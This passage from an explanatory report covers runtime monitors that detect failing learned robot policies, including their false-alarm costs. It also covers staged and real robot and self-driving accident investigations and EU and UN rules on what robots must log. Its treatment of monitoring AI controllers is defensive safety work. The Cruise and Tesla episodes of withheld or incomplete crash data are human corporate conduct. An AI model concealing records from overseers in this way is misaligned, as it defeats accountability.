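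Other monitors use data that the policy has already computed. The detector in *SAFE* (2025) is a small network trained on the policy's internal numbers from successful and failed runs. On simulated tasks it hadn't been trained on, its best version ranked a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It took less than a thousandth of a second per decision. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals that take little computation because they catch different failures. One detects problems early but is less accurate than the other, and it is especially good when a robot keeps retrying the same movement.

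*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) monitors which objects in the camera image influence the policy's next movement. It calculates how much of this influence comes from the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, the robot's gripper and everything else. It compares the pattern with that of a successful run, allowing for differences in speed, and stops the robot if the pattern stays abnormal for three seconds. In one run, the instruction concerned a bowl and a drawer, but a plate became the main influence on the policy's movements, and the monitor stopped the robot after five seconds.

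Across four simulated policies, the monitor stopped between 87% and 100% of failed runs and between 3% and 5% of successful ones. The 100% was for π0.5, which failed only 11 times. A monitor that catches just 76% of failures would catch all 11 about one time in twenty, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. In most of the failures the monitor didn't catch, the policy attended to the right object but the gripper missed it.

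The policies needed supervision. Darwish and colleagues also gave them 87 new instructions built from familiar verbs and objects. A language model classed 24 of these as feasible, and human reviewers who hadn't seen its labels agreed with 85% of them across all 87 instructions. No policy completed any of the 24 feasible instructions. One policy, OpenVLA, often carried out a task from its training instead, and in 13 cases it created a hazard that the instruction hadn't called for, such as tipping over a wine bottle.

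### When an alarm is worth acting on

A monitor can detect most failures and still make things worse. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied this by saving the full state of a simulated robot at regular points and restarting it from each one. They could then compare letting the policy continue with running a scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, sometimes let go of the object, and backed away.

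A policy called OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 runs. Only 14 of these runs included a point from which the policy had at least an even chance of succeeding by continuing. With the recovery script as a second option, 34 runs included a point with at least an even chance of success, and the last such point typically came at step 64 of 220. A simple monitor that raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress did so at step 133 on average.

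The same monitor caught 88% of failures and wrongly flagged 7.25% of successful runs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues asked whether stopping and resetting the robot at each alarm would save effort. They set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of an ordinary successful run at 0.1. Their figures imply the following for 1,000 attempts, of which about 137 would fail:

saved by stopping failures early: 137 × 0.079 ≈ 11 resets
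lost through false alarms: 863 × 0.0725 × 1.24 ≈ 78 resets

The monitor would break even only if its false-alarm rate were about 1%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would need a rate of no more than about 3%. Such low rates are hard to reach because thresholds don't transfer well to new tasks. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set up a detector like the one in *SAFE* to give 5% false alarms, it gave 26.5% on test runs.

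These costs fit a factory better than a home. Every failure in the study was a robot running out of time, so a missed failure caused no damage. If a missed failure could injure somebody, a care provider might reasonably accept many false alarms, though people who hear too many may start to ignore them. The results show that a detection rate is of little use unless we also know what happens after the alarm and how much time is left.

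### Fisher's objection

Michael Fisher, who helped to develop the verified decision programs described earlier, argues that engineers rely too much on monitors. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher (2021) criticises a "far too popular" approach in which engineers build an autonomous system, let it act freely, and use a monitor to flag bad behaviour. Fisher would instead have them verify how and why the system makes its decisions. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues, 2021) adds that greater autonomy requires stronger verification, because there is no human to fall back on for difficult decisions.

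Fisher co-authored both papers on ROSMonitoring and objects only to using monitors as a substitute for a well-designed system. In Rose's flat, a monitor might correctly detect that the robot had failed to call within 30 seconds, but then send its warning through the same broken hub.

One reply is that engineers often can't verify a robot's decisions. Scott and colleagues write that traditional methods can't assure systems built from off-the-shelf components and machine learning, and that monitoring is a significant improvement on testing alone. A learned policy has no list of rules for a model checker to work through. Fisher proposes designing robots that use learning to recognise patterns and adapt, and an explicit program to make decisions. That is good advice for new robots, but it doesn't help a hospital that has already bought one with a vision-language-action model.

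Another reply is that a monitor can prevent bad behaviour as well as flag it. In a Simplex design, engineers verify a backup in advance and the monitor switches to it before harm occurs, so the approach includes some of the proof that Fisher asks for. The objection remains convincing where no safe backup exists, or where the alarm comes too late, as it often did in the experiments by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues. The evidence supports Fisher and colleagues' recommendation to combine several techniques. A proof can cover the decision program, tests can cover perception, and a monitor can check the assumptions that connect the two.

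### What an investigator can learn from a violation

A violation report gives the requirement that was broken and the time. In ROSMonitoring, the warning can also include the message's topic and content. If the 30-second rule is broken, an investigator knows that no call reached the monitor in time, but can't tell from the warning whether the hub was offline, the calling software crashed, or the robot's call was lost on its way to the monitor. Temel makes a similar criticism of ModelPlex and Simplex, which detect that a robot has broken a limit but don't explain how its decisions led there.

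Engineers can narrow down the causes of a failure by monitoring smaller requirements. If separate monitors check that the hub is online, that the calling software responds and that a call follows each detected fall, their combined verdicts point to the part that failed. ModelPlex similarly separates wrong assumptions about the surroundings from wrong decisions by the controller. *Monitoring ROS2* cites work that used runtime verification to tell faults apart on the humanoid robot Robonaut2.

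Alarms from learned policies are harder to interpret, because a high score means only that the run differs from successful ones. Darwish and colleagues' monitor gives a better clue to the cause than most, since its record can show that a plate drew the policy's attention away from the bowl. But researchers disagree about how far attention explains a network's behaviour, and Temel cites work showing that it often doesn't reflect what caused an output.

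Investigators can test a suspected cause by adding the monitor to the replay experiment described earlier, which replaces the damaged sensors' readings with clean ones. The monitor then checks whether each run follows the rule that every real fall must lead to a call. If the robot breaks the rule even with clean readings, new sensors alone wouldn't have been enough to help Rose.

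## What recorded data has shown in accident investigations

Accident investigators ask what happened, why it happened, and what has to change to prevent it from happening again. Winfield and colleagues take these questions from safety-critical industries such as aviation and healthcare and apply them to robots.

A robot's log can often settle what the robot did. To find out why, investigators must also examine everything that should have prevented the accident, and much of that lies outside the robot. Safety researchers picture these protections as slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The log of Rose's robot covered its sensors and its connection, but not the rule that the cleaner had to disinfect it. The third question is about a changed system, so a record of the old system can suggest a remedy but can't prove that it works.

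In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues add that investigators shouldn't accept a robot's own account without checking it. They expect a recorder to improve safety only as part of an inquiry that also uses evidence from witnesses and experts.

### Few robot accidents on record

There is little data on robot accidents of any kind. When Winfield and colleagues searched a US government database of workplace accidents since 1984 for the word "robot", they found 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. Another US agency counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 alone, so the search evidently missed many. For comparison, factories worldwide were using over 2.4 million industrial robots at the time.

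A Finnish study of 25 severe accidents found that only about 20% occurred while the machine was running automatically without a disturbance, and many happened while people were fixing a fault. A recorder that works only during normal operation would miss a large share of accidents.

Accidents involving surgical robots are better documented because a US regulator collects reports about them. Between 2000 and 2013 it received 10,624 reports, including reports of 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths, from more than 1.75 million operations. Excluding cars, Winfield and colleagues knew of only one accident involving a robot that works among the public. A security robot bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall, and they knew about it only because a newspaper reported it.

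### A staged accident with a care robot

Because there were so few real cases to study, the British research project RoboTIPS staged its own. The first was Rose's accident, which the team rehearsed in April 2022 and ran in full that July at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Volunteers played the injured person and the witnesses, while a Pepper robot followed a script. In the rehearsal all the volunteers were men, so Rose was renamed Ross, and only the man who played him knew the full scenario. Two investigators inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and read the robot's log.

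According to RoboTIPS, the investigators correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident both times. In the blog post *Our first mock social robot accident and investigation*, Alan Winfield (2022) notes that the testimony in the rehearsal wasn't always reliable. He withholds the detailed findings to avoid spoiling the July event. RoboTIPS promised a full journal report, but no title in the project's list, *publications and useful links*, matches it. Without that report, outsiders can't tell which log entries led the investigators to their answer, or whether the witnesses alone would have been enough.

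In June 2023 the project investigated an invented case in which a girl became addicted to her robotic dog. A software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. The team staged only the inquiry, partly because acting out psychological harm to a child would have been unethical. RoboTIPS reports that the investigators used the log and the testimony to find the cause of the misbehaviour.

### The exoskeleton that stopped

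The project has published much more about its third staged accident, in February 2024. Paul, a warehouse worker, wears a powered suit that helps him lift boxes. He gets into a scuffle with his colleague Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores his manager's advice to take a break and keeps working alone. A box then falls on his face, and a supervisor finds him unconscious. Paul later says the suit stopped responding. His manager suspects Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

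The recorder stored 12 values once a second, but a fault that day stopped it from capturing the muscle sensor data. The log contained no movement of the suit's arms during the scuffle, so Paul might not have pushed Mike, but without the muscle data the investigators had low confidence about what happened. The log could also have missed a quick shove, which can begin and end between two records a second apart.

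Every value in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell, so the investigators were highly confident that the suit had lost power. Winfield and colleagues call this "clear and unambiguous evidence of the power loss", but in the same paper they recommend the "heartbeat" entry mentioned earlier, because a failed recorder could also produce zeros.

The second statement is correct. Two of the values were elbow temperatures, and a joint doesn't cool to zero in a second, so those zeros can't have been measurements. They show only that no valid reading reached the log. A power cut could cause that, but so could a broken Bluetooth link if the laptop fills in missing values with zeros.

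The testimony makes a power cut much more likely. Paul couldn't move his arms to protect his face, and the paramedic found the suit too stiff to move. A lost Bluetooth link would explain the zeros but not the stiffness. The organisers had disconnected the power themselves, so the investigators' conclusion was correct. The case is good evidence for combining a log with witness testimony, but not for treating the log as proof.

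For safety, the organisers cut the suit's power while Paul wasn't moving a box, but the investigators' published finding was that it lost power while he was lifting one. The finding therefore fits the script better than the physical event that the log recorded.

The investigators recommended an alarm to alert the wearer if the muscle sensors fail, but they may have mistaken a fault in the recording for a fault in the sensors. The suit responds to those sensors, and Winfield and colleagues report that it was otherwise operating normally.

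The investigators found the data hard to understand, and asked for software to plot or replay it and for an exoskeleton expert on the team. They also thought they should have read the log before the interviews to ask more precise questions. But they saw a danger in reading it first, since a log can be persuasive even when it covers only part of what happened.

### What the staged accidents can't show

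The project's inventors claim in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* that without a recorder, finding out what a robot was doing before an accident, and why, is "more or less impossible". Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same accident, showing the log to only some of them, and comparing their answers. RoboTIPS had only one team per accident, and every team had the log, so the exoskeleton paper's conclusion that the recorder played a critical role is plausible but untested.

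The investigators weren't entirely independent either. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) planned to keep the project's researchers off the investigating team. But the investigators in the Pepper rehearsal, Lars Kunze and Keri Grieman, both appear as authors in the project's publication list. The Responsible Technology Institute's *Successful accident investigation for RoboTIPS project* names Carl Macrae as the lead investigator of the exoskeleton accident. He is an expert on accident investigation, but he also co-wrote the 2020 plan and the study that introduced Rose.

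Nobody briefed these investigators on the accidents beforehand. But people who helped develop a recorder may rely on its data more readily than a police officer or an insurer would. The project had also published a complete solution to Rose's case, including a diagram of its causes, before anyone acted out the accident.

### How Uber's software lost track of a pedestrian

A real accident provides stronger evidence. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's test software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

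Uber gave the investigators a large set of data and, at their request, a playback of the sensor readings. The investigators used these to reconstruct how the software had classified the woman and what path it had predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Nowhere |
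| 4.2 | A vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, and the system reported no faults. The problem was that whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore treated the woman as a new object with no history of movement after each change, and never determined that she was crossing the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

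The NTSB's figures allow a rough calculation of the effect of this. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from the point of collision and moving at about 20 metres per second. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so reaching full braking took 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds.

distance while the braking builds up: 20 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6 ≈ 25.7 metres
speed after that: 20 − 5 × 1.4² ÷ 2 = 15.1 metres per second
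distance at full braking: 15.1² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16.3 metres
total: about 42 metres

If the software had predicted her path correctly at that moment and braked without delay, the car could have stopped in time. The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car had little more than 20 metres left to stop.

Two further design decisions then took effect. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard in an emergency, in case of a false alarm, and not to alert the operator during that second. And if the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software wouldn't brake that hard just to soften the impact. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

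Investigators used the log to tell these causes apart, and each suggested a different remedy. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it, and to brake hard even if a collision is unavoidable. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber, the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Volvo ran simulations of its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Both results favour the company that produced them, and Volvo's simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

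### Checking Uber's log against other records

Volvo's control units also recorded several seconds around the impact, and the NTSB found that their data on the car's movement matched Uber's. This is good evidence that the speeds in Uber's log were genuine, but it doesn't confirm the classifications, which Volvo's units didn't record.

Records also contradicted the operator, who told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no interaction near that time. A streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip, and a camera inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Without these records, an investigator might have blamed Uber's tablet for distracting her.

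The video from the car's forward-facing camera was genuine, but it could have misled the inquiry. The woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, which makes the accident look almost unavoidable for a human driver. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that people could see much further than the video suggested. In a police test, an officer in the driver's seat could make out a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet (nearly 200 metres) away.

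The log met most of the conditions for tracing a decision. It contained the inputs, the software's changing estimates of its surroundings, its planned actions and the moment when the operator took over. But because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB couldn't tell whether the car had begun to slow before the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

Uber's self-driving unit had organisational failings that no log could have revealed. It had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan, and less than five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and the company's inadequate risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes.

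### Cruise and the video that officials were shown

Good records are of little use if the company that holds them gives an incomplete account. In the San Francisco accident mentioned at the start, on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

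Cruise's data included a video of the dragging, and many employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, when Cruise met officials. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to show officials the video instead of describing the dragging. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the playback, and the employees didn't mention the dragging. Cruise also left it out of a written report to the federal road safety regulator. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

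Engineers could fully trace the taxi's decision, but officials couldn't because they depended on Cruise to choose what they received and point out what mattered. A tamper-evident log wouldn't have helped on its own, since officials could be misled without anyone altering a record. They would have needed the complete data and someone on their own staff who could read it.

### Tesla and the missing crash data

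The dispute in the Tesla case was about whether the data still existed. *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He bent down to pick up a phone, and the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

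According to evidence at the trial, the car sent crash data to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy. For years, Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it didn't have the data. Their expert then recovered traces of the upload from the car's computer, and Tesla found the data on its servers. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) accuses the company of trying to hide the data from the court. Tesla's lawyers have called its handling of the data clumsy but not deliberate.

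The recorder had worked, but a party with an interest in the outcome held the only full copy of the data. A hash held by an outsider would be most valuable in such a case, because it would have proved from the first day that the data existed.

Tesla argued that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control. In August 2025, the jury still found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The data could show what the driver and the car did, but the jury also had to judge whether Tesla should have designed and marketed the system differently.

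### Investigations in 2026

In a more recent crash, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver said the car had been on Autopilot, and the woman's family sued both the driver and Tesla (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB has since found that the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

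Both accounts could be true, because Autopilot may have been on until the driver overrode it. Investigators can reconcile them only with a record of human interventions, which in this case helps the manufacturer. The record doesn't settle the family's claim that the design was defective, since a court could still ask whether a car should respond to a fully pressed accelerator when a house is in front of it.

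Two other cases depend on knowing which software was running. In May 2026, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began to investigate Avride, which makes driverless technology, after 16 crashes in Texas. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes the recall that followed in August. The recall covers 223 vehicles running software older than version RC-01-05, which could make a car change lanes without leaving a safe distance. If each car's log includes the software version, investigators can check whether a particular crash involved the faulty software.

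The Waymo case concerns the third question, whether a remedy worked. Waymo's driverless taxis had been passing stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, and the company finished updating the software to fix this on 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles a year later because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update.

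This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the update failed. The number of incidents also depends on how long NHTSA counted them and how far the cars drove, and the total mileage isn't public. If 10 incidents occurred in one million miles before an update and 15 in three million miles afterwards, 60% would have come after it, even though the rate per mile had halved. Investigators therefore need the mileage to judge the update. To find out why the update failed in a particular case, they need that car's record of what it detected and decided.

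### Learning from an accident and paying for it

The NTSB investigates to improve safety and doesn't assign blame. US law bars people from using any part of its reports in a civil lawsuit for damages. Like the aviation rule described earlier, this is meant to encourage openness. It had limited effect in Tempe, where the operator gave an account that the records contradicted. She also had reason to worry about the police, who were investigating the same crash. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

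The inventors of the ethical black box want it to serve both learning and accountability. Winfield and colleagues put learning first, but Winkle and colleagues, the same six people, write that the recorder should inform investigations "specifically in establishing accountability and responsibility".

These aims conflict less over logs than over interviews. A witness may withhold information for fear of a lawsuit, but a sensor reading stays the same regardless of who might see it later. Investigators could therefore share the log with a court and keep the interviews confidential. But companies decide in advance what to record, and one that expects its logs to appear in court may choose to store less, unless the law requires it to store certain data.

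Lawsuits over liability can also uncover information that would otherwise stay hidden. The victims' lawyers recovered the evidence of Tesla's upload because they were suing the company. However, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia argue that very large damages discourage useful innovation. They have asked an appeals court to overturn the verdict against Tesla, or at least to limit the punitive damages to about $129 million, three times the compensation.

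Their argument is about liability for causing an accident, and lawmakers could accept it while still punishing companies severely for withholding records. The Cruise and Tesla cases strongly support such penalties. A company has good reason to hand over its data if it faces small damages for a crash and large ones for hiding the data.

For a care robot, it isn't clear who would receive the data. Winfield and colleagues found no agency for social robots comparable to the NTSB, and doubted that the British regulators for care homes and workplaces had the expertise to investigate. They proposed a team of independent experts and one of the manufacturer's senior engineers, who would help to interpret the log. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB could compare Uber's data with Volvo's, but in Rose's flat the same company might supply the robot, the log and the engineer.

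## What the law requires robots to record

Three sets of rules require some robots to keep records. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and covers factory robots along with many other machines. New United Nations rules cover self-driving cars, buses and lorries. The EU's AI Act requires logs from AI systems that it classes as high-risk, some of which control robots.

The rules differ in what a robot must record, what triggers the recording, how long the data must last and who may read it. A care robot like Rose's could fall outside all of them.

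### Two logs under the Machinery Regulation

The recording duties are in Annex III of the regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The annex lists the health and safety requirements a machine must meet before a manufacturer can sell it in the EU.

Control systems in general must have a "tracing log" that records data about interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on the market. The log must cover the five years after each upload. Unlike the ethical black box draft, the log preserves a history of versions, so an authority could establish which version was running when an accident happened.

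The annex doesn't define "intervention", but its section on protection against corruption suggests a meaning. That section requires a machine to collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software, and of changes to the software or its configuration. On this reading, the log would show that a technician had changed a safety setting, but not that a relative had used the app to send Rose's robot to the kitchen or that the cleaner had wiped its sensors with disinfectant. The five years run from an upload, so it's unclear how long a record must last if somebody intervenes without uploading anything.

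A second duty applies only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. These must record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for one year after collection. For example, a warehouse robot that used learning software to decide when to stop for people would have to log data on those decisions.

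The term "self-evolving" clearly covers a robot that keeps learning after it is sold, but it is less clear whether it covers one with a policy that the manufacturer trained once and then froze. If it doesn't, many robots that run on neural networks won't have to log decisions.

These clauses give only national authorities access to either log. An authority must make a reasoned request, and the data serves "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine with the annex. The clauses give an injured person, an insurer or an accident investigator no right to the data, though a court may have other powers to demand it. One year is also short for a lawsuit, since the Tesla trial in Florida took place more than six years after the crash.

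### What a driverless vehicle must record

A UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules come as two texts because countries control vehicle safety differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

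Both texts require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, already required one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*. The new rules extend the requirement to vehicles that do all the driving.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a DSSAD must record time-stamped events, such as when someone switches the automated system on or off, the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for, or the system falls back to a safer state. It must also continuously record data around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's movement and sensor data. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, explains that investigators can use this data to check whether the system followed the correct response protocols.

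The series must include images. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a correction of 16 April 2026 that required them from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. Negotiators agreed the same correction for the Global Technical Regulation. The draft changed again before the vote, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists data recording specifications among the June changes to Regulation No. 185. Recorder designers therefore need the interval from the adopted annex, which may differ from the April correction.

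Seven seconds of recording would have been enough in Tempe, where Uber's software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The time after the trigger also matters, because Cruise's taxi hit the woman, stopped, and then dragged her. Whether 7 seconds would cover such a sequence depends on how long the vehicle stops before moving again.

Recording that depends on a trigger also misses events that don't set it off. When Waymo's taxis passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone, there was no collision to start a recording. The working group on vehicle recorders is discussing near misses for a second phase, but according to the notes of its March 2026 meeting, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, members still had to clarify what a near miss is and how recording one would improve safety.

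### When the UN rules take effect

Neither text was binding everywhere on the day of the vote. Regulation No. 185 can't take effect before late January 2027, because the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026 and countries then had six months from the notice to object (United Nations, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported, too early, that the regulation would enter into force in about a month.

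The Global Technical Regulation has to be adopted into each country's law to apply there. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that governments are expected to start adopting some or all of such a text, or to give written notice if they decide they can't. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley says the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations. American manufacturers may follow it anyway so they can sell the same vehicle abroad.

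Manufacturers of driverless vehicles can choose to follow SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), but the law does not require them to. The document specifies a minimum set of data to record and a common format, on the grounds that the driving system could be "the only witness" of a collision.

### Logging under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may pose a risk, monitor it after its sale and supervise its operation. Beyond this, the article lets the makers of most systems decide what to log. It prescribes specific entries, such as the database searched, only for remote biometric identification.

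Other articles require both the provider, which is usually the maker, and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Authorities can demand the provider's logs through a reasoned request. In a case like Rose's, if the retirement complex controlled a copy of the logs, the investigators wouldn't depend entirely on the manufacturer.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The amendment also changes how the Act applies to machinery, so readers can no longer rely on the original 2024 text to tell whether Article 12 covers a factory robot's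 safety software.

| | Machinery Regulation, tracing log | Machinery Regulation, decision log | UN rules, DSSAD | AI Act, Article 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Interventions and versions of safety software | Data on safety-related decisions | Time-stamped events; movement, sensor data and images around a trigger | Events relevant to risk and monitoring |
| What starts a recording | An intervention or upload | A decision by a software-based safety system | A listed event, or a trigger such as a collision | Events during use, largely at the maker's choice |
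| Retention | Five years after the upload | One year after collection | Months for data around a trigger, judging by industry comments on heavy vehicles | At least six months |
| Readers | A national authority, on reasoned request | A national authority, on reasoned request | "Authorized entities"; some data on the vehicle's own display | The provider and the user organisation; authorities on reasoned request |

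### Does any of these rules require reasons?

The DSSAD comes close to recording what an investigator needs to trace a decision, but it does not record the reasons for that decision. In February 2026 the working group approved definitions for "detected objects", so the data can show what the vehicle's software had detected. In Tempe, this would have helped to reveal that the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. The guidance does not call for a record of the options that the planner rejected or why it rejected them. The DSSAD therefore provides a good record of inputs and actions, but it does not meet level 4 of the IEEE's scale for accident investigators, which requires reasons.

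Article 12 of the AI Act requires events to be logged. A maker could also monitor the system by logging its reasons, but the article doesn't require this.

The Machinery Regulation's duty to log data on the "decision-making process" is the one most likely to require robots to record their reasons. Read broadly, it would cover the options a robot considered and why it chose one, which Temel's TRACE design records. On a narrow reading, a robot that stops for a worker would need to log only the measured distance and the command to stop. The purpose of the log favours the narrow reading. Authorities may use it only to check that the machine meets the annex, for example that it stayed within its "defined task and movement space", and they can usually check that from inputs and outputs. Manufacturers also couldn't fully comply with the broad reading if they used a neural network whose reasons nobody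 can extract, though the annex requires them only to come as close as possible to an objective that current technology can't meet.

Yet the same annex does require a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, including "what it is going to do and why". The annex's definition of operators includes people who clean or move the machine, so Rose's cleaner would count if the regulation covered the robot.

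This clause does not require the manufacturer to store the robot's answer. A robot could tell the cleaner "I'm going to the kitchen to look for Rose" and keep no record of the sentence or what produced it. The IEEE's separate grades for users and investigators leave the same gap. A law that required manufacturers to store the answer together with the supporting log entries would let somebody check the answer against the log.

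### Robots that fall outside

The UN regulation applies to passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers (categories M1 to M3, N1 to N3, L6 and L7, according to GlobalAutoRegs). Pavement delivery robots, drones and hospital trolleys don't normally fall into any of these categories.

In the EU, the Machinery Regulation covers many of the robots that the vehicle rules leave out. But it excludes electrical household appliances for domestic use if they come under the EU's laws on electrical or radio equipment. A home robot vacuum cleaner is therefore likely to fall outside both sets of rules, and it doesn't seem to fit any of the AI Act's high-risk uses. Its maker may still keep detailed logs, but these three laws don't require any.

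A retirement complex might buy Rose's robot as professional equipment, which would make the household exclusion less likely to apply. Even then, the decision log covers systems "ensuring safety function", and the annex is about the risks that a machine creates. A function that stops the robot from running into Rose clearly qualifies. The fall alarm protects her from a danger that the robot didn't cause, so a manufacturer could argue that it isn't a safety function. If that argument held, the law would require a year of data on how the robot avoided collisions but no data on why it failed to call for help after a fall.

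The AI Act might fill the gap if the robot had a high-risk function. Emotion recognition is one listed use, so a robot designed to detect Rose's mood could need logs when a simpler robot with the same fall alarm did not. That would be odd for an accident inquiry, because the risk that triggers the logging duty has little to do with the fall.

None of the EU rules would protect Rose if her flat were in Bristol, where researchers staged her accident, unless the maker also sold the same model in the EU and left the recorder in the units it sold in Britain. The Machinery Regulation's new duties also don't apply to robots that were already on the EU market before January 2027, so an older care robot may stay in use for years without being subject to them.

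### Storage and proportionality

The suppliers who will have to build the new recorders generally support the UN rules but think the rules may demand too much data. *Shaping the standard*, from the European association of automotive suppliers (CLEPA), warns that "excessive or non-essential data retention" could raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicle design and slow compliance.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) summarises a paper by CLEPA and OICA, the international association of vehicle manufacturers. They object that existing triggers for recording data in lorries and buses, such as sudden deceleration or the vehicle's last stop, are unreliable signs of a crash. They consider sudden deceleration too sensitive for data that has to be stored for several months. They would rely on a detected collision, together with either the system that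 fires the airbags or a new independent trigger.

A rough calculation shows when this matters. Suppose a lorry brakes hard enough to start a recording five times a day. One camera saves ten images a second for 14 seconds, and each image takes up 307,200 bytes, the size in the ethical black box draft's example. Over 180 days that comes to

307,200 × 10 × 14 × 5 × 180 ≈ 38.7 gigabytes

An ordinary memory card could hold this data, so cost is a weak objection to storing it in the vehicle. Cost is a stronger objection if a company uploads everything, since 100,000 such lorries would produce about 3.9 million gigabytes. If recording were triggered only by a collision, a lorry that crashed once in that time would store 43 megabytes.

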